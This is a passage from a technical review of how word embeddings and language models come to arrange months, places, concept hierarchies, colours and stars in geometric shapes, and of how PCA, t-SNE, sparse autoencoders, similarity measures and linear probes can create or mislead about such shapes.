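A map has two dimensions, so its waves can run in any direction. The formulas still apply on a regular grid, but the 48 contiguous US states are unevenly spaced. Karkada and colleagues therefore built an artificial M* in which the entry for two states depends only on the distance between their centres, and computed its eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the country, as waves would, but less regularly, and those of the Wikipedia embeddings look similar. This test is looser than the ones for months and years because Karkada and colleagues chose the two constants in the artificial M* by eye and compared the resulting maps visually. They report that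 the choice of constants hardly affects the patterns.

Symmetries other than a shift work the same way. Storan and colleagues proved a general version of the result and tested it on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Transposing two chords by the same interval, or turning both upside down, roughly preserves how often they occur together. The chord embeddings matched the predicted arrangement, two interleaved circles, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. For stars and other celestial objects, the relevant symmetry is rotation of the sky, and the predicted waves are those of a sphere. Word embeddings from four astronomy books, which total only 131,000 tokens, matched the true positions much less closely, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55. Storan and colleagues report that an idealised model would do about as well with so little text.

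### Why a linear probe can read a coordinate from waves

None of these components is the coordinate itself. The year 1950 does not sit halfway along some axis between 1900 and 2000. A linear probe can still recover the year, because it computes a weighted sum of the components and a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. For x between −1 and 1,

x = (2/π) × [sin(πx) − ½ sin(2πx) + ⅓ sin(3πx) − …]

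The first wave accounts for 61% of the variance in x, the first two for 76%, the first three for 83% and the first ten for 94%. Each extra wave improves the estimate less than the one before, and doubling the number of waves roughly halves the remaining squared error.

A map needs more components for the same precision. A probe that uses all waves up to some frequency needs a number of components proportional to that frequency on a timeline, but to its square on a map. Karkada and colleagues prove that, with r components and D dimensions, the squared error is at most of the order of

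r^(−1/D)

Halving the probe's error takes about twice as many components for years and four times as many for latitude and longitude. The proof assumes that the words are evenly spaced on a continuum that wraps round and that slower waves have larger eigenvalues. In a test on the years 1900 to 2020, the error on the years used to fit the probe fell at about the predicted rate.

This explains why probes can succeed with only a few principal components. It also means that we should expect to be able to recover latitude even from a model that has learned only which words occur together.

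### Removing the months from each other's company

In the theory so far, the circle depends on the months' co-occurrence with one another. Karkada and colleagues tested this with a deletion experiment. They took the statistics of English Wikipedia for 25,000 words and set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to what chance would produce, which turns the months' 12 × 12 block of M* into zeros. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings.

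The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products were close to the original month-to-month entries of M*, which the model had never received.

The circle depends on the embedding having a limited number of dimensions. In the idealised theory, an embedding with enough dimensions reproduces M* exactly, including the zeros, and the circle disappears. An embedding with 1,000 dimensions can keep only the strongest patterns in the whole table, and the deleted block is too small to change those much, so the circle remains.

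The information comes from other seasonal words. "Ski" appears more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all texts are about winter and half are about summer, and that words occur independently within each kind of text. "December", "January" and "ski" occur at 1.5 times their average rate in winter texts and 0.5 times in summer texts, while "beach" does the opposite. Then "December" and "ski" co-occur (1.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 2 = 1.25 times as often as they would by chance, and "December" and "beach" co-occur (1.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5) / 2 = 0.75 times as often. "January" has the same two ratios, so the two months get similar vectors even if no text mentions both.

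The general version treats the time of year as a latent variable, a quantity that never appears in the statistics but affects many of them. Each seasonal word i has a time t_i at which it is most common, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − t_i)]

where g is a hump-shaped function, the same for every word. Averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) [1 + K(t_i − t_j)]

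for some function K that depends only on g. Co-occurrence relative to chance now depends only on the interval between the two words' seasons. The translation symmetry, which the first part of the theory had to assume, follows from the model.

The robustness follows from the same argument as for analogies. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while deleting the months' 144 entries cannot shift any eigenvalue by more than 24. A further calculation shows that if seasons and yes-or-no attributes such as gender affect co-occurrence independently, they occupy separate directions of the embedding and do not disturb each other.

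The model simplifies a good deal, since real words differ in how sharply they peak and are not spread evenly over the year. Two smaller experiments support its main claim. Karkada and colleagues factorised a table containing only the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal helper words, again with the month-to-month entries set to zero, and the circle returned. When the number words "one" to "seventeen" were the helpers instead, the months came out in the wrong order. The error shrank as more helpers were added, and it shrank faster with seasonal words than with random ones. They ranked words as seasonal by how strongly their embeddings aligned with those of the months, so these tests show that a few well-chosen words are enough. The main experiment avoids this choice by using the whole vocabulary.

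### Trees of concepts

Categories fit naturally on a tree, rather than a circle or a line, because they branch from general concepts to specific ones: every owl is a bird, and every bird is an animal. Karkada and colleagues did not explain the geometry of such hierarchies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) extends their approach to hierarchies.

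They measure distance in WordNet, a database of English that records which concepts are kinds of which others. The distance between two words is the number of steps between them in this network. "Tree" is one step from "plant" and two from "organism", for example. The assumption is that, apart from random variation, co-occurrence relative to chance depends only on this distance. On Wikipedia the average entry of M* does fall steadily with distance, roughly as

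f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

which gives 1.97 for a word with itself, 0.57 at one step, 0.17 at two, 0.05 at three and 0.01 at four.

Their main illustration has seven words. "Organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Filling in M* with the fitted formula and computing the eigenvectors gives these four leading patterns:

| Eigenvalue | Organism | Plant | Animal | Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish |
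|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2.71 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The first pattern depends only on a word's level in the tree. The second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. Nava and Wyart prove that this coarse-to-fine order holds for perfectly regular trees of any depth, provided the kernel is positive and decreases with distance.

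The proof again uses a symmetry: swapping the two branches below any word leaves all distances in the tree unchanged. Consider a pattern that is positive on the plant branch and negative on the animal branch. "Organism" is equally far from both branches, so their contributions to it cancel and its score stays at zero. For the same reason, a pattern that contrasts flowers with trees leaves the animals' scores at zero. The eigenvectors therefore divide into those that depend only on level and those that contrast the two branches below a single word. The order follows because the calculation for a large branch contains the calculation for a smaller one, which guarantees that the leading eigenvalue of the larger contrast is at least as big.

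Some gaps between eigenvalues are small. In the example, the fifth eigenvalue, 1.73, is close to the pair at 1.80 and belongs to another pattern that depends only on level. Random variation in real text can easily mix patterns with such similar eigenvalues, so Nava and Wyart compare whole sets of leading patterns. For each k, they compute how much of the space spanned by the first k measured patterns lies within the space spanned by the first k predicted ones.

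The main test used 11,735 words with a reasonably clear main sense and sampled regular trees of 15 words, up to 5,000 for each starting word. The overlap in word2vec-style embeddings was well above that for shuffled words. It also stayed above a stricter baseline that rearranged the same 15 vectors within the tree, so the overlap depends on the order within the hierarchy as well as on the words being related.

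The same held in Gemma 2B, where Nava and Wyart used the unembedding vectors. The model compares these vectors with its last hidden state to score each possible next token. Each token has one fixed unembedding vector, so these vectors are the part of a transformer most like a word embedding.

The selection of trees favours the theory. WordNet is irregular, and some of its concepts have several parents, but the sampled trees have exactly two branches at every split. Only 21 starting words had enough suitable descendants. With smaller trees of seven words, 144 starting words qualified, and most of their trees still scored above the stricter baseline.

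### Does the geometry come from text or from what concepts must do?

In an earlier account, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) start from the assumption that moving a hidden state along the direction for a concept changes the probability of that concept but not of unrelated ones. Changing "bird" to "fish" should alter which animal the model mentions but not whether it mentions an animal, so the step from "bird" to "fish" must be perpendicular to the direction for "animal".

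It follows that the vector for a narrower concept is the vector for the broader one plus a perpendicular refinement:

mammal = animal + refinement, with animal · refinement = 0

A set of alternatives forms the corners of a solid shape, so mammal, bird, reptile and fish form a tetrahedron. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 957 WordNet concepts in Gemma and found that the change from a broad concept to a narrower one was close to perpendicular to the broad concept's vector.

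Nava and Wyart applied the same measurement to artificial embeddings built only from the fitted co-occurrence formula. The refinements were again nearly perpendicular, though not exactly, even without noise. The pattern can therefore arise in embeddings that perform no operations, so it is weaker evidence that the model arranges concepts to control them separately. Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation may be useful to the model but does not arise because of that usefulness.

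Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. Park and colleagues first whiten the vectors, rescaling the space so that they vary equally in every direction. In 2,048 dimensions, this leaves most vectors almost perpendicular regardless of their meaning. The same near-right angles appeared for categories of random words and for untrained unembedding vectors. "Joy" and "sadness" were also perpendicular, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions.

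A small example, adapted from theirs, shows that even an arbitrary category can pass the test. Suppose six tokens have vectors of length 1 that are all perpendicular to one another, and the average of any three represents a category. The average has an inner product of 1/3 with itself and with each of the three members. The difference between a member and the average is therefore exactly perpendicular to the average, whatever the tokens mean. For a token outside the category, the difference has an inner product of −1/3 with the average, so it is not perpendicular. The common check of replacing true parents with random ones therefore breaks the pattern even when the categories are meaningless.

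This objection applies less to the coarse-to-fine order than to the right angles, so the order is better evidence of learned hierarchy. Vectors that are all equally long and perpendicular have no leading patterns, so nothing would make plants and animals separate before birds and fish. Nava and Wyart also repeated their main test on Gemma's vectors without whitening and found the same result.

Both accounts have so far dealt mostly with single-token concepts. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' method cannot handle "Babe Ruth" as a kind of baseball player. The paper instead fits a linear map from the narrower concept's hidden state at an earlier layer to the broader concept's hidden state at a later layer.

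### From word vectors to transformers

The proofs about months, maps and trees cover word embedding models, whose training reduces to factorising M*. No comparable proof exists for transformers, which also learn from word order and longer contexts. The evidence that the same explanation applies to transformers is that their embeddings form matching shapes.

Karkada and colleagues took hidden states from Gemma 2 2B, a later model than Gemma 2B, for prompts such as "The month of the year is April". The months formed the predicted circle and the years formed the predicted open curve. The leading patterns in the hidden states also resembled the theoretical ones, as did those from EmbeddingGemma, a 308-million-parameter model that turns whole texts into vectors.

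Tokenization also affected the representations. Gemma 2 2B splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had unusually similar hidden states. For US states, the first principal component mainly separated two-token names, such as New York, from the rest, and Karkada and colleagues omitted it from the comparison.

Co-occurrence statistics can account for the circle of months but not for how context corrects the position of "May". Gemma placed the bare word off the circle at every layer, but after "The month of the year is", the word moved towards its proper place as the layers used the context.

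Nava and Wyart also looked for trees in hidden states, which depend on context. In the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B (about one billion parameters), the overlap with the predicted patterns was above the baselines but much lower than for the unembedding vectors. They used each word alone as the prompt and did not search for the best layer, so a more careful choice of prompt and layer might narrow the gap.

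A plausible reason for the overall agreement is that transformers learn simple statistics first. Karkada and colleagues cite several studies in which models learned correlations between pairs of tokens before more complex ones, and later learning may build on the resulting geometry. But they ran the deletion experiment only on word embeddings. Removing the seasonal statistics from a text and training a small transformer on what remains would test the explanation more directly.

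## Finding structure without labels, and the shapes that methods create

Karkada and colleagues knew which order to look for in the vectors for months and years. Researchers exploring an unfamiliar model often don't know what structure to expect, so they plot its vectors in two or three dimensions and look for a pattern. This has led to real discoveries, but several of the usual methods also produce arcs, waves or clusters from ordinary data.

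### Principal components and multidimensional scaling

Principal component analysis (PCA) computes how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. The principal components are the eigenvectors of this covariance matrix. Very different datasets can have the same covariance matrix, and therefore the same principal components. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, illustrate this with a single cloud of points, a set of separate clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

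Classical multidimensional scaling (MDS) starts from a table of distances, so it also works for items that have no vectors. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, describe the procedure:

1. Square the distances. From each entry, subtract its row average and its column average, add the overall average, and multiply by −½. If the distances came from vectors, the result is the Gram matrix of those vectors after subtracting their average.
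2. Compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of this table.
3. Multiply each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, and use the first two or three as coordinates.

For example, points at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line have squared distances of 1, 1 and 4. The first step turns these into the inner products of the centred positions, −1, 0 and 1, and the other two steps put the points back on a line. With straight-line distances, MDS gives the same picture as PCA.

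### Horseshoes and phantom waves

The line bends if the table understates large distances. Suppose the two end points appear to be 1.5 apart instead of 2, while each is still 1 from the middle point. The three points then form a triangle instead of a straight line, with the middle point 0.66 away from the line between the other two. With more points, the triangle becomes an arch, which statisticians call a horseshoe.

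Understated distances are common because many measures of difference level off. Two words that share no contexts are already as different as the measure allows, however far apart their meanings are. Diaconis and colleagues analysed evenly spaced points on a line from 0 to 1, using 1 − e^(−d) as the squared distance between points that are d apart. The two leading patterns are approximately

sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½))

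with eigenvalues of about 0.07 and 0.02. Plotting one against the other gives the horseshoe. The co-occurrence kernel of Karkada and colleagues has the same exponential form, so the open curve of historical years in word embeddings is a horseshoe too.

Diaconis and colleagues measured how often each pair of 401 members of the US House of Representatives disagreed across 669 votes from 2005. MDS produced two horseshoes, one for each party. The order of members along the curves mostly matched a lobby group's ratings of how liberal they were, although MDS separated two groups of fairly liberal Republicans who had taken the liberal side on different bills. The order was therefore informative, but the bend only reflected how the distances levelled off.

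PCA produces similar shapes from anything that changes smoothly over time or space. Shinn named them "phantom oscillations" in a 2023 paper, and Dyer and Kording wrote a comment on it. A random walk is an extreme case. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) notes that its principal components are sine waves. In a long walk through many dimensions, the first component follows half a cosine cycle and accounts for about 61% of the variance, and the second follows a full cycle and accounts for about 15%. Because cos 2θ = 2 cos² θ − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola, even though every step was random.

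A single signal can also produce several components. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all respond with the same bell-shaped curve z(t) but start at slightly different times. A small delay τ changes the response to roughly z(t) + τz′(t), so PCA produces a second component shaped like the slope of the first. In population genetics, nearby populations tend to be genetically similar, which creates periodic patterns in PCA maps. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) warns that these patterns interfere with the search for traces of past migrations.

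Compression inside a model can have the same effect. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) shows that the vectors a large language model uses to track the number of characters in a line of text form a rippled curve. A toy calculation in the paper takes 150-dimensional vectors arranged in a circle, each similar only to its neighbours, and approximates them as closely as possible in five dimensions. Similarity then rises and falls repeatedly with distance around the circle. Such ripples arise whenever a model packs many ordered vectors into a few dimensions.

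### Maps of neighbours

t-SNE and UMAP, two popular methods for drawing such plots, mainly try to keep neighbours together. t-SNE gives each item i a set of neighbour weights proportional to

exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²)

where d_ij is the distance to item j, and it sets σ_i so that every item has about the same effective number of neighbours. It computes a second set of weights from the positions in the plot, proportional to 1 / (1 + distance²), and moves the points until the two sets match as well as possible. UMAP links each item to its nearest neighbours, then pulls linked items together and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart.

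Both methods preserve long distances poorly. t-SNE's measure of mismatch heavily penalises separating close neighbours but only lightly penalises placing distant items together, so the gap between two clusters means little. Cluster size also means little, because adjusting σ_i evens out dense and sparse regions. If the number of neighbours is set low, either method can split a featureless cloud into clumps.

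PCA can also suggest clusters where t-SNE shows none. Marchetti (2026), in *Beyond Explained Variance*, re-examined nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The published PCA plot seemed to show clusters, but t-SNE showed a ring. Persistent homology, which links points over increasing distances and records the loops that last, also indicated a ring. Marchetti then worked out that if the points were spread evenly round a circle, most pairs would have a cosine similarity near 1 or −1. The teeth roughly followed this pattern, which is better evidence of a ring than the t-SNE plot alone.

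### Searching for circles with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers usually interpret each dictionary vector as a separate feature. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used these dictionaries to look for features that need at least two dimensions.

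Two dictionary vectors could span the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active for most points on it. Because training penalises the number of active vectors, the autoencoder tends to learn many similar vectors that point to different parts of the circle. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped dictionary vectors by cosine similarity. They rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time, leaving out states for which no vector in the group was active, and applied PCA to the reconstructions.

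They scored each group in two ways. The separability index measures how much information the two plotted coordinates share, at the rotation where they share least. It is near zero for independent properties but higher for a circle, where knowing one coordinate always narrows down the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow band across the plot. It is high if one coordinate is usually inactive, which suggests that the plot combines separate features.

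In GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, the search covered 1,000 groups. The days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a ring in the right order. They ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores, although a different combination put the months 105th. Engels and colleagues had already picked out these rings by eye and plotted the components that showed them best, usually the second and third. The rings are unusual by these scores, but someone relying on the scores alone would have to look through dozens of other groups to find them. It is unclear why so few of those groups had a recognisable meaning.

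A ring also doesn't prove that the model has a single two-dimensional feature. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) examined dates and colours in embeddings from Google's Gemini. It took a hand-picked subset of the dictionary vectors, ignored their directions and applied PCA only to how active each one was. The curved shapes still appeared. Separate features for particular dates can therefore produce a ring if neighbouring features tend to be active together.

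### What a circle proves

A ring of months in calendar order shows that neighbouring months have more similar vectors than distant ones, and that December is a neighbour of January. The model must have learned this, since the spelling of the names doesn't give their order. The circular shape adds little information, because any similarity that falls off smoothly round a loop produces it. The ring also doesn't show that the model can calculate with months. GPT-2 has rings for both days and months, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" correctly, when guessing would get about 7, and 10 of 144 about months, when guessing would get about 12.

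Whether a shape means anything more depends on what we compare it with. Three null models, or comparisons that lack the structure in question, are useful:

| Null model | What it keeps | What a better result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The vectors | The vectors are related to the labels |
| Smoothed noise | The order and the smoothness | There is structure beyond a smooth order |
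| Untrained network | The architecture and the tokens | Training produced the structure |

Shuffling is the easiest comparison to beat because it destroys the order along with everything else, so any smooth data will do better. A researcher can also compare the real vectors with smoothed noise, which consists of random vectors that vary as gradually along the calendar, analyzed the same way. If the noise forms the same circle, the shape shows only that the real vectors vary smoothly. Comparison with an untrained network reveals similarities that come from shared tokens, such as the digits that 1835 and 1935 have in common.

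*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) follows hidden states from layer to layer, using shuffled labels and an untrained network as controls. It also repeats its plots with PCA, t-SNE and UMAP. Agreement among the three helps rule out artifacts of any one method, but they all start from the same vectors and will reflect the same smoothness.

Smoothed noise produces a different frequency in each component, with the slowest first, so a fast pattern in the first few components is a good sign of something other than smoothness. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) found such a pattern in a small network trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei. The first two components of the network's embeddings for the number of protons separated even numbers from odd ones. Switching between even and odd is the fastest alternation possible, so smoothness alone would put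 it last.

### Comparing two geometries

If there is a reference geometry, such as a map, we can compare its whole table of similarities with that of the embeddings, without choosing a plot. We can also compare two models this way, or two stages in the training of one model.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the similarity of every pair of items in each space and correlates the two lists, usually by rank:

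RSA = rank correlation of A_ij and B_ij over all pairs i < j

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), in its common linear form, uses the Gram matrices K and L of the two sets of vectors after subtracting each set's average:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

Both sums run over all entries, so CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables. Neither measure changes if we rotate one set of vectors or multiply all its coordinates by the same number.

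RSA by rank also ignores any change that keeps the similarities in the same order, so the straight line and the bent triangle in the horseshoe example match perfectly. The result also depends on the similarity measure. The invented months at the start have January and July at (±3, 0) and April and October at (0, ±1). When we compare them with four evenly spaced points on a circle, RSA gives 0 using distances and 1 using cosine similarities.

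CKA depends on the sizes of similarities, so directions with high variance dominate it. The same months have a CKA of 0.78 with the circle. If we move April and October to the same point, the CKA between the old and new vectors is still 0.99, although the new vectors no longer distinguish the two months.

The pairs in these tables are not independent, because moving one item changes all of its similarities. Significance tests therefore shuffle whole items rather than individual pairs. Comparing the geometry with a model's behaviour is also a useful check. *Context Is King* (2026) used RSA to measure how well eight models arranged concepts in a ring that the prompt had described. Models with higher RSA scores also had flatter rings (rank correlation 0.93) and were better at naming neighbours on the ring (0.83). Larger models tended to do better on these measures, which may explain part of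 these correlations.

### What can go wrong with cosine similarity

Cosine similarity can hide structure in embeddings. For example, four months could be evenly spaced on a circle and share a third coordinate of 10, so that January is (1, 0, 10), April (0, 1, 10), July (−1, 0, 10) and October (0, −1, 10). The months still form a circle, but cosine similarity is 0.99 for neighbouring months and 0.98 for opposite ones. Without the third coordinate, these values would be 0 and −1. The vectors lie in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy, and the third coordinate accounts for nearly all of their similarity.

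Subtracting the average vector solves this problem only if the shared coordinate is the same for every word, but it may vary with something irrelevant, such as how common a word is. If April's third coordinate is 5, January's cosine similarity is 0.976 to April and 0.980 to July, so January appears closer to July. Subtracting the average makes this worse, changing the similarities to −0.75 for April and 0.22 for July. Only removing the third coordinate restores the circle.

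Real models have dimensions this dominant. In the study of Llama-2-7B described earlier, the variance along the first principal component was almost 6,700 times the variance along the birth-year direction. A difference in birth year would barely change the cosine similarity between the full vectors.

Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, measured the effect on comparisons between models. The study compared vectors for 21 emotions in the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Five of the six models had similar geometries, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. The base version of Gemma 3 1B correlated at only about 0.20 with all the others. Its anisotropy was 0.997, on a scale where 1 means that all vectors point the same way.

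Jeong had already subtracted the average of the 21 emotion vectors. Rescaling the table of similarities cannot help either, because shifting or stretching all the entries together doesn't change correlations. The low score might mean that this Gemma model arranges emotions differently, or just that the measure is unreliable here. Jeong recommends reporting anisotropy next to every comparison. This is especially relevant to small models, which had higher anisotropy (rank correlation with size −0.88).

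### Colour words and colour perception

Colour is a natural test of what text conveys about the senses, because researchers have measured the differences people see between colours. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compares models trained only on text against CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distance corresponds to perceived difference. Its axes are lightness, red to green, and blue to yellow.

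They used a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour samples. For each of the 18 most common terms, the average position of the samples with that name gave its place in the colour space. On the model side, they put each term into 366 simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged its hidden states. They measured the similarity of two colours as

exp(−0.001 × distance²)

so that all very different colours count as about equally dissimilar. They then compared the tables using Kendall's τ, which is the share of comparisons that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely.

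The study also trained a linear probe to predict each sample's colour. The scores below are for the best layer of each transformer. The probe score is the variance explained minus the variance explained for randomly reassigned colours.

| Source | RSA (τ) | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| PMI, three words on each side | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| fastText, a static embedding | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| BERT-large | 0.24 | 0.76 |
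| ELECTRA-large | 0.23 | 0.78 |

All four RSA scores are significantly above zero, and none of the scores for shuffled colours are. But the match is modest. A τ of 0.24 means the two tables agree on the order in about 62% of comparisons. The match comes mostly from broad groups of similar colours, such as violet with purple and pink, and the order within these groups doesn't consistently match. These results are not enough to show that the models have learned a colour wheel.

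The transformers' advantage is also smaller than it first appears. BERT's RSA score is almost the same as fastText's, even though it is the best score from many layers. Abdou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that BERT represents colour markedly better than the simple baselines. RoBERTa-large reached 0.33 on colour words without a sentence, but scores in that setting varied greatly between layers and averaged near zero for the other two models. Three small versions of BERT, with roughly 11 to 42 million parameters, had best scores of 0.08 to 0.11, below fastText.

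The probe scores are high for every source, probably because of how the test works. The vector for a colour sample is an average of the vectors for the 18 terms, weighted by how many people chose each term. A linear probe can recover these weights from almost any 18 distinct vectors, and the weights indicate a good deal about the colour. Random vectors for the terms might also do well, and would be a better control than random colours.

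Longer colour descriptions match less well. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, collected 953,522 colour names invented by internet users, such as "mustard taxi yellow". Embeddings generally matched the colours poorly, especially for more subjective names. fastText was again a strong baseline. After seeing some examples, though, the same transformers were surprisingly good at judging whether one named colour was "darker" or "lighter" than another. Their hidden states may therefore contain information about colour that a comparison with CIELAB misses.

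### A sphere of stars

The night sky is a sharper test, because some objects have different neighbours on a sphere than on a flat chart. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, studied seven models with 32 to 235 billion parameters, far larger than the others in this section. They used 188 objects: 85 bright stars, the 88 constellations and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters.

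The researchers inserted each object's name into 25 prompts, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and took the hidden state at the last token. PCA reduced these states to a few components without using the objects' positions. A linear regression fitted to all the other objects then predicted each object's place on the sphere. With eight components, six of the seven models reached R² values of 0.65 to 0.85 and median errors of 12° to 21° at their best layers. A random guess would typically be 90° off, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10° to 15°.

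Astronomers record positions as declination and right ascension, the sky's versions of latitude and longitude. Two stars that are close together on a sphere appear at opposite edges of a flat chart of these two numbers if the line where right ascension jumps from 360° to 0° runs between them.

Squared distances add up across coordinates, so Berdnikov and Liokumovich modelled the squared distances between the hidden states as a weighted sum of five tables, one for each of a sphere's three coordinates and one each for a chart's right ascension and declination. They could not separate the effect of declination from that of one sphere coordinate, because the two are almost identical. The other two sphere coordinates had clearly positive weights, while right ascension had a weight of zero or less. The leading components therefore arrange the objects on a sphere, with no sign of the chart's edge.

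The result depends heavily on the prompts. With general prompts, such as "the temperature of X is", R² was close to zero in the top eight components and weak even in the top 32. Berdnikov and Liokumovich started with more varied prompts and kept those about close neighbours at night because these worked better. Leaving out one object at a time does not correct for that choice.

The prompts also suggest a simpler explanation. At the end of "the closest constellation to X is", the model has to predict the name of a neighbour. Objects in the same part of the sky have similar answers, so their hidden states should be similar too. If similarity falls off smoothly with the angle between two objects, the leading components will be the three coordinates of a sphere, for the same reason that calendar dates form a circle when their similarity falls off smoothly around the year. Overlapping answers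 could then produce the sphere without the model using a stored globe. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open how the models construct the sphere and whether co-occurrence in text explains it.

They also don't know what the sphere is for. When they asked for coordinates directly, the models that reason before answering placed most stars and other non-constellation objects within 1° of their true positions, far more precisely than the regression could. gpt-oss-120b, the only one of the seven models whose hidden states showed little sign of a sphere, was this accurate for over 70% of the objects.

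## What a probe's accuracy shows

Suppose we give each of the 48 contiguous US states a vector of 300 random numbers and train a linear probe to predict its latitude. The probe will fit all 48 latitudes perfectly, although the vectors have nothing to do with geography. If we train it on 38 states and test it on the other ten, it will typically do slightly worse than guessing the average latitude for each, so its R² will be a little below zero.

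Random numbers do not represent latitude, even when a probe fitted to them matches it perfectly. Real cases are harder to judge, because a probe can score well even on new items for reasons that have little to do with what the model has learned.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe predicts a property from a vector h as a weighted sum of its entries, w·h + b. For a numerical property, researchers usually find the weights w and the constant b by ridge regression, which minimises

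Σ (y_i − w·h_i − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The sum runs over the training items, y_i is the true value for item i, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises large weights. If λ is zero, this is ordinary least squares. As λ grows, the weights shrink and all predictions move towards the training average. After subtracting the averages of the vectors and of the property, the solution is

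w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ Hᵀy

where H is the table of vectors, with one row per item, and I is the identity matrix.

The perfect fit in the example comes from having 300 weights to choose and only 48 values to match. A perfect fit is often possible with real hidden states too. In *RAPTOR* (2026), a linear rule could separate the training items without error in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer.

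We can calculate roughly what to expect from random 300-number vectors when λ is zero:

| Training items | R² on training items | R² on new items |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 1 | −0.15 |
| 250 | 1 | −5.1 |
| 600 | 0.50 | −1.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | −0.06 |

A probe predicts worst when the number of training items is close to the number of dimensions, because it then needs very large weights to fit those items. The ridge penalty prevents this.

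Careful researchers therefore divide their items into three groups. They fit the weights on training items, choose settings such as λ and the layer using validation items, and compute the final score once, on test items not used in either step. When items are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation instead, dividing the items into, say, five parts and testing on each in turn. Barenholtz chose λ within the training set, from up to 29 values between 0.01 and 100,000, by predicting each training item from the others.

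*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) is close to the invented example. It trains probes on 48 prompts, half of them politically sensitive, using hidden states of up to 4,096 numbers, and reports accuracy on the same 48 prompts. The paper acknowledges that this accuracy means little by itself, so it also trains "null probes" on unrelated pairs of topics, such as food and technology, to see whether they score just as well.

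### From accuracy to representation

The usual argument is short: the probe succeeds, so the model represents the property. It depends on at least four premises:

1. The probe succeeds on items that are really new to it.
2. Its success comes from how the model arranges its vectors, and not from what the probe has memorised.
3. It relies on the property itself, and not on something that happens to accompany it.
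4. The property would not be decodable unless the model represented it.

Random numbers don't satisfy the first premise. Trained models usually satisfy a basic version of it, but common mistakes in study design can inflate the probe's score.

### Related items, lucky layers and extra dimensions

A random split can put closely related items in both the training and test sets. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied step-by-step solutions written by two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They copied hidden states from these solutions, one at a time, into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They then used a probe to predict from each hidden state whether copying it would produce the right answer.

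The solutions average about 200 tokens, and the hidden states within each one are strongly correlated. A random split could have put states from the same question in both the training and test sets, so the probe could have scored well by recognising the question. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore kept all the states from each question on the same side of the split.

Map probes have a milder version of this problem. If Lyon is in the training set and Marseille is in the test set, a probe can place Marseille roughly by learning what French names have in common. Barenholtz tested this by leaving whole continents out of training. For Pythia-2.8B, R² fell from 0.75 to −0.31 for latitude and from 0.79 to −0.74 for longitude. When the Americas were left out, the median longitude error for places there was 142 degrees.

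This test is hard to pass because the probe also has to extrapolate. If the vectors encode longitude as a set of waves, a weighted sum that approximates a straight line across Europe and Asia may not continue that line across the Atlantic. The result is evidence against a single longitude axis shared by all continents, but the vectors could still encode some other kind of map.

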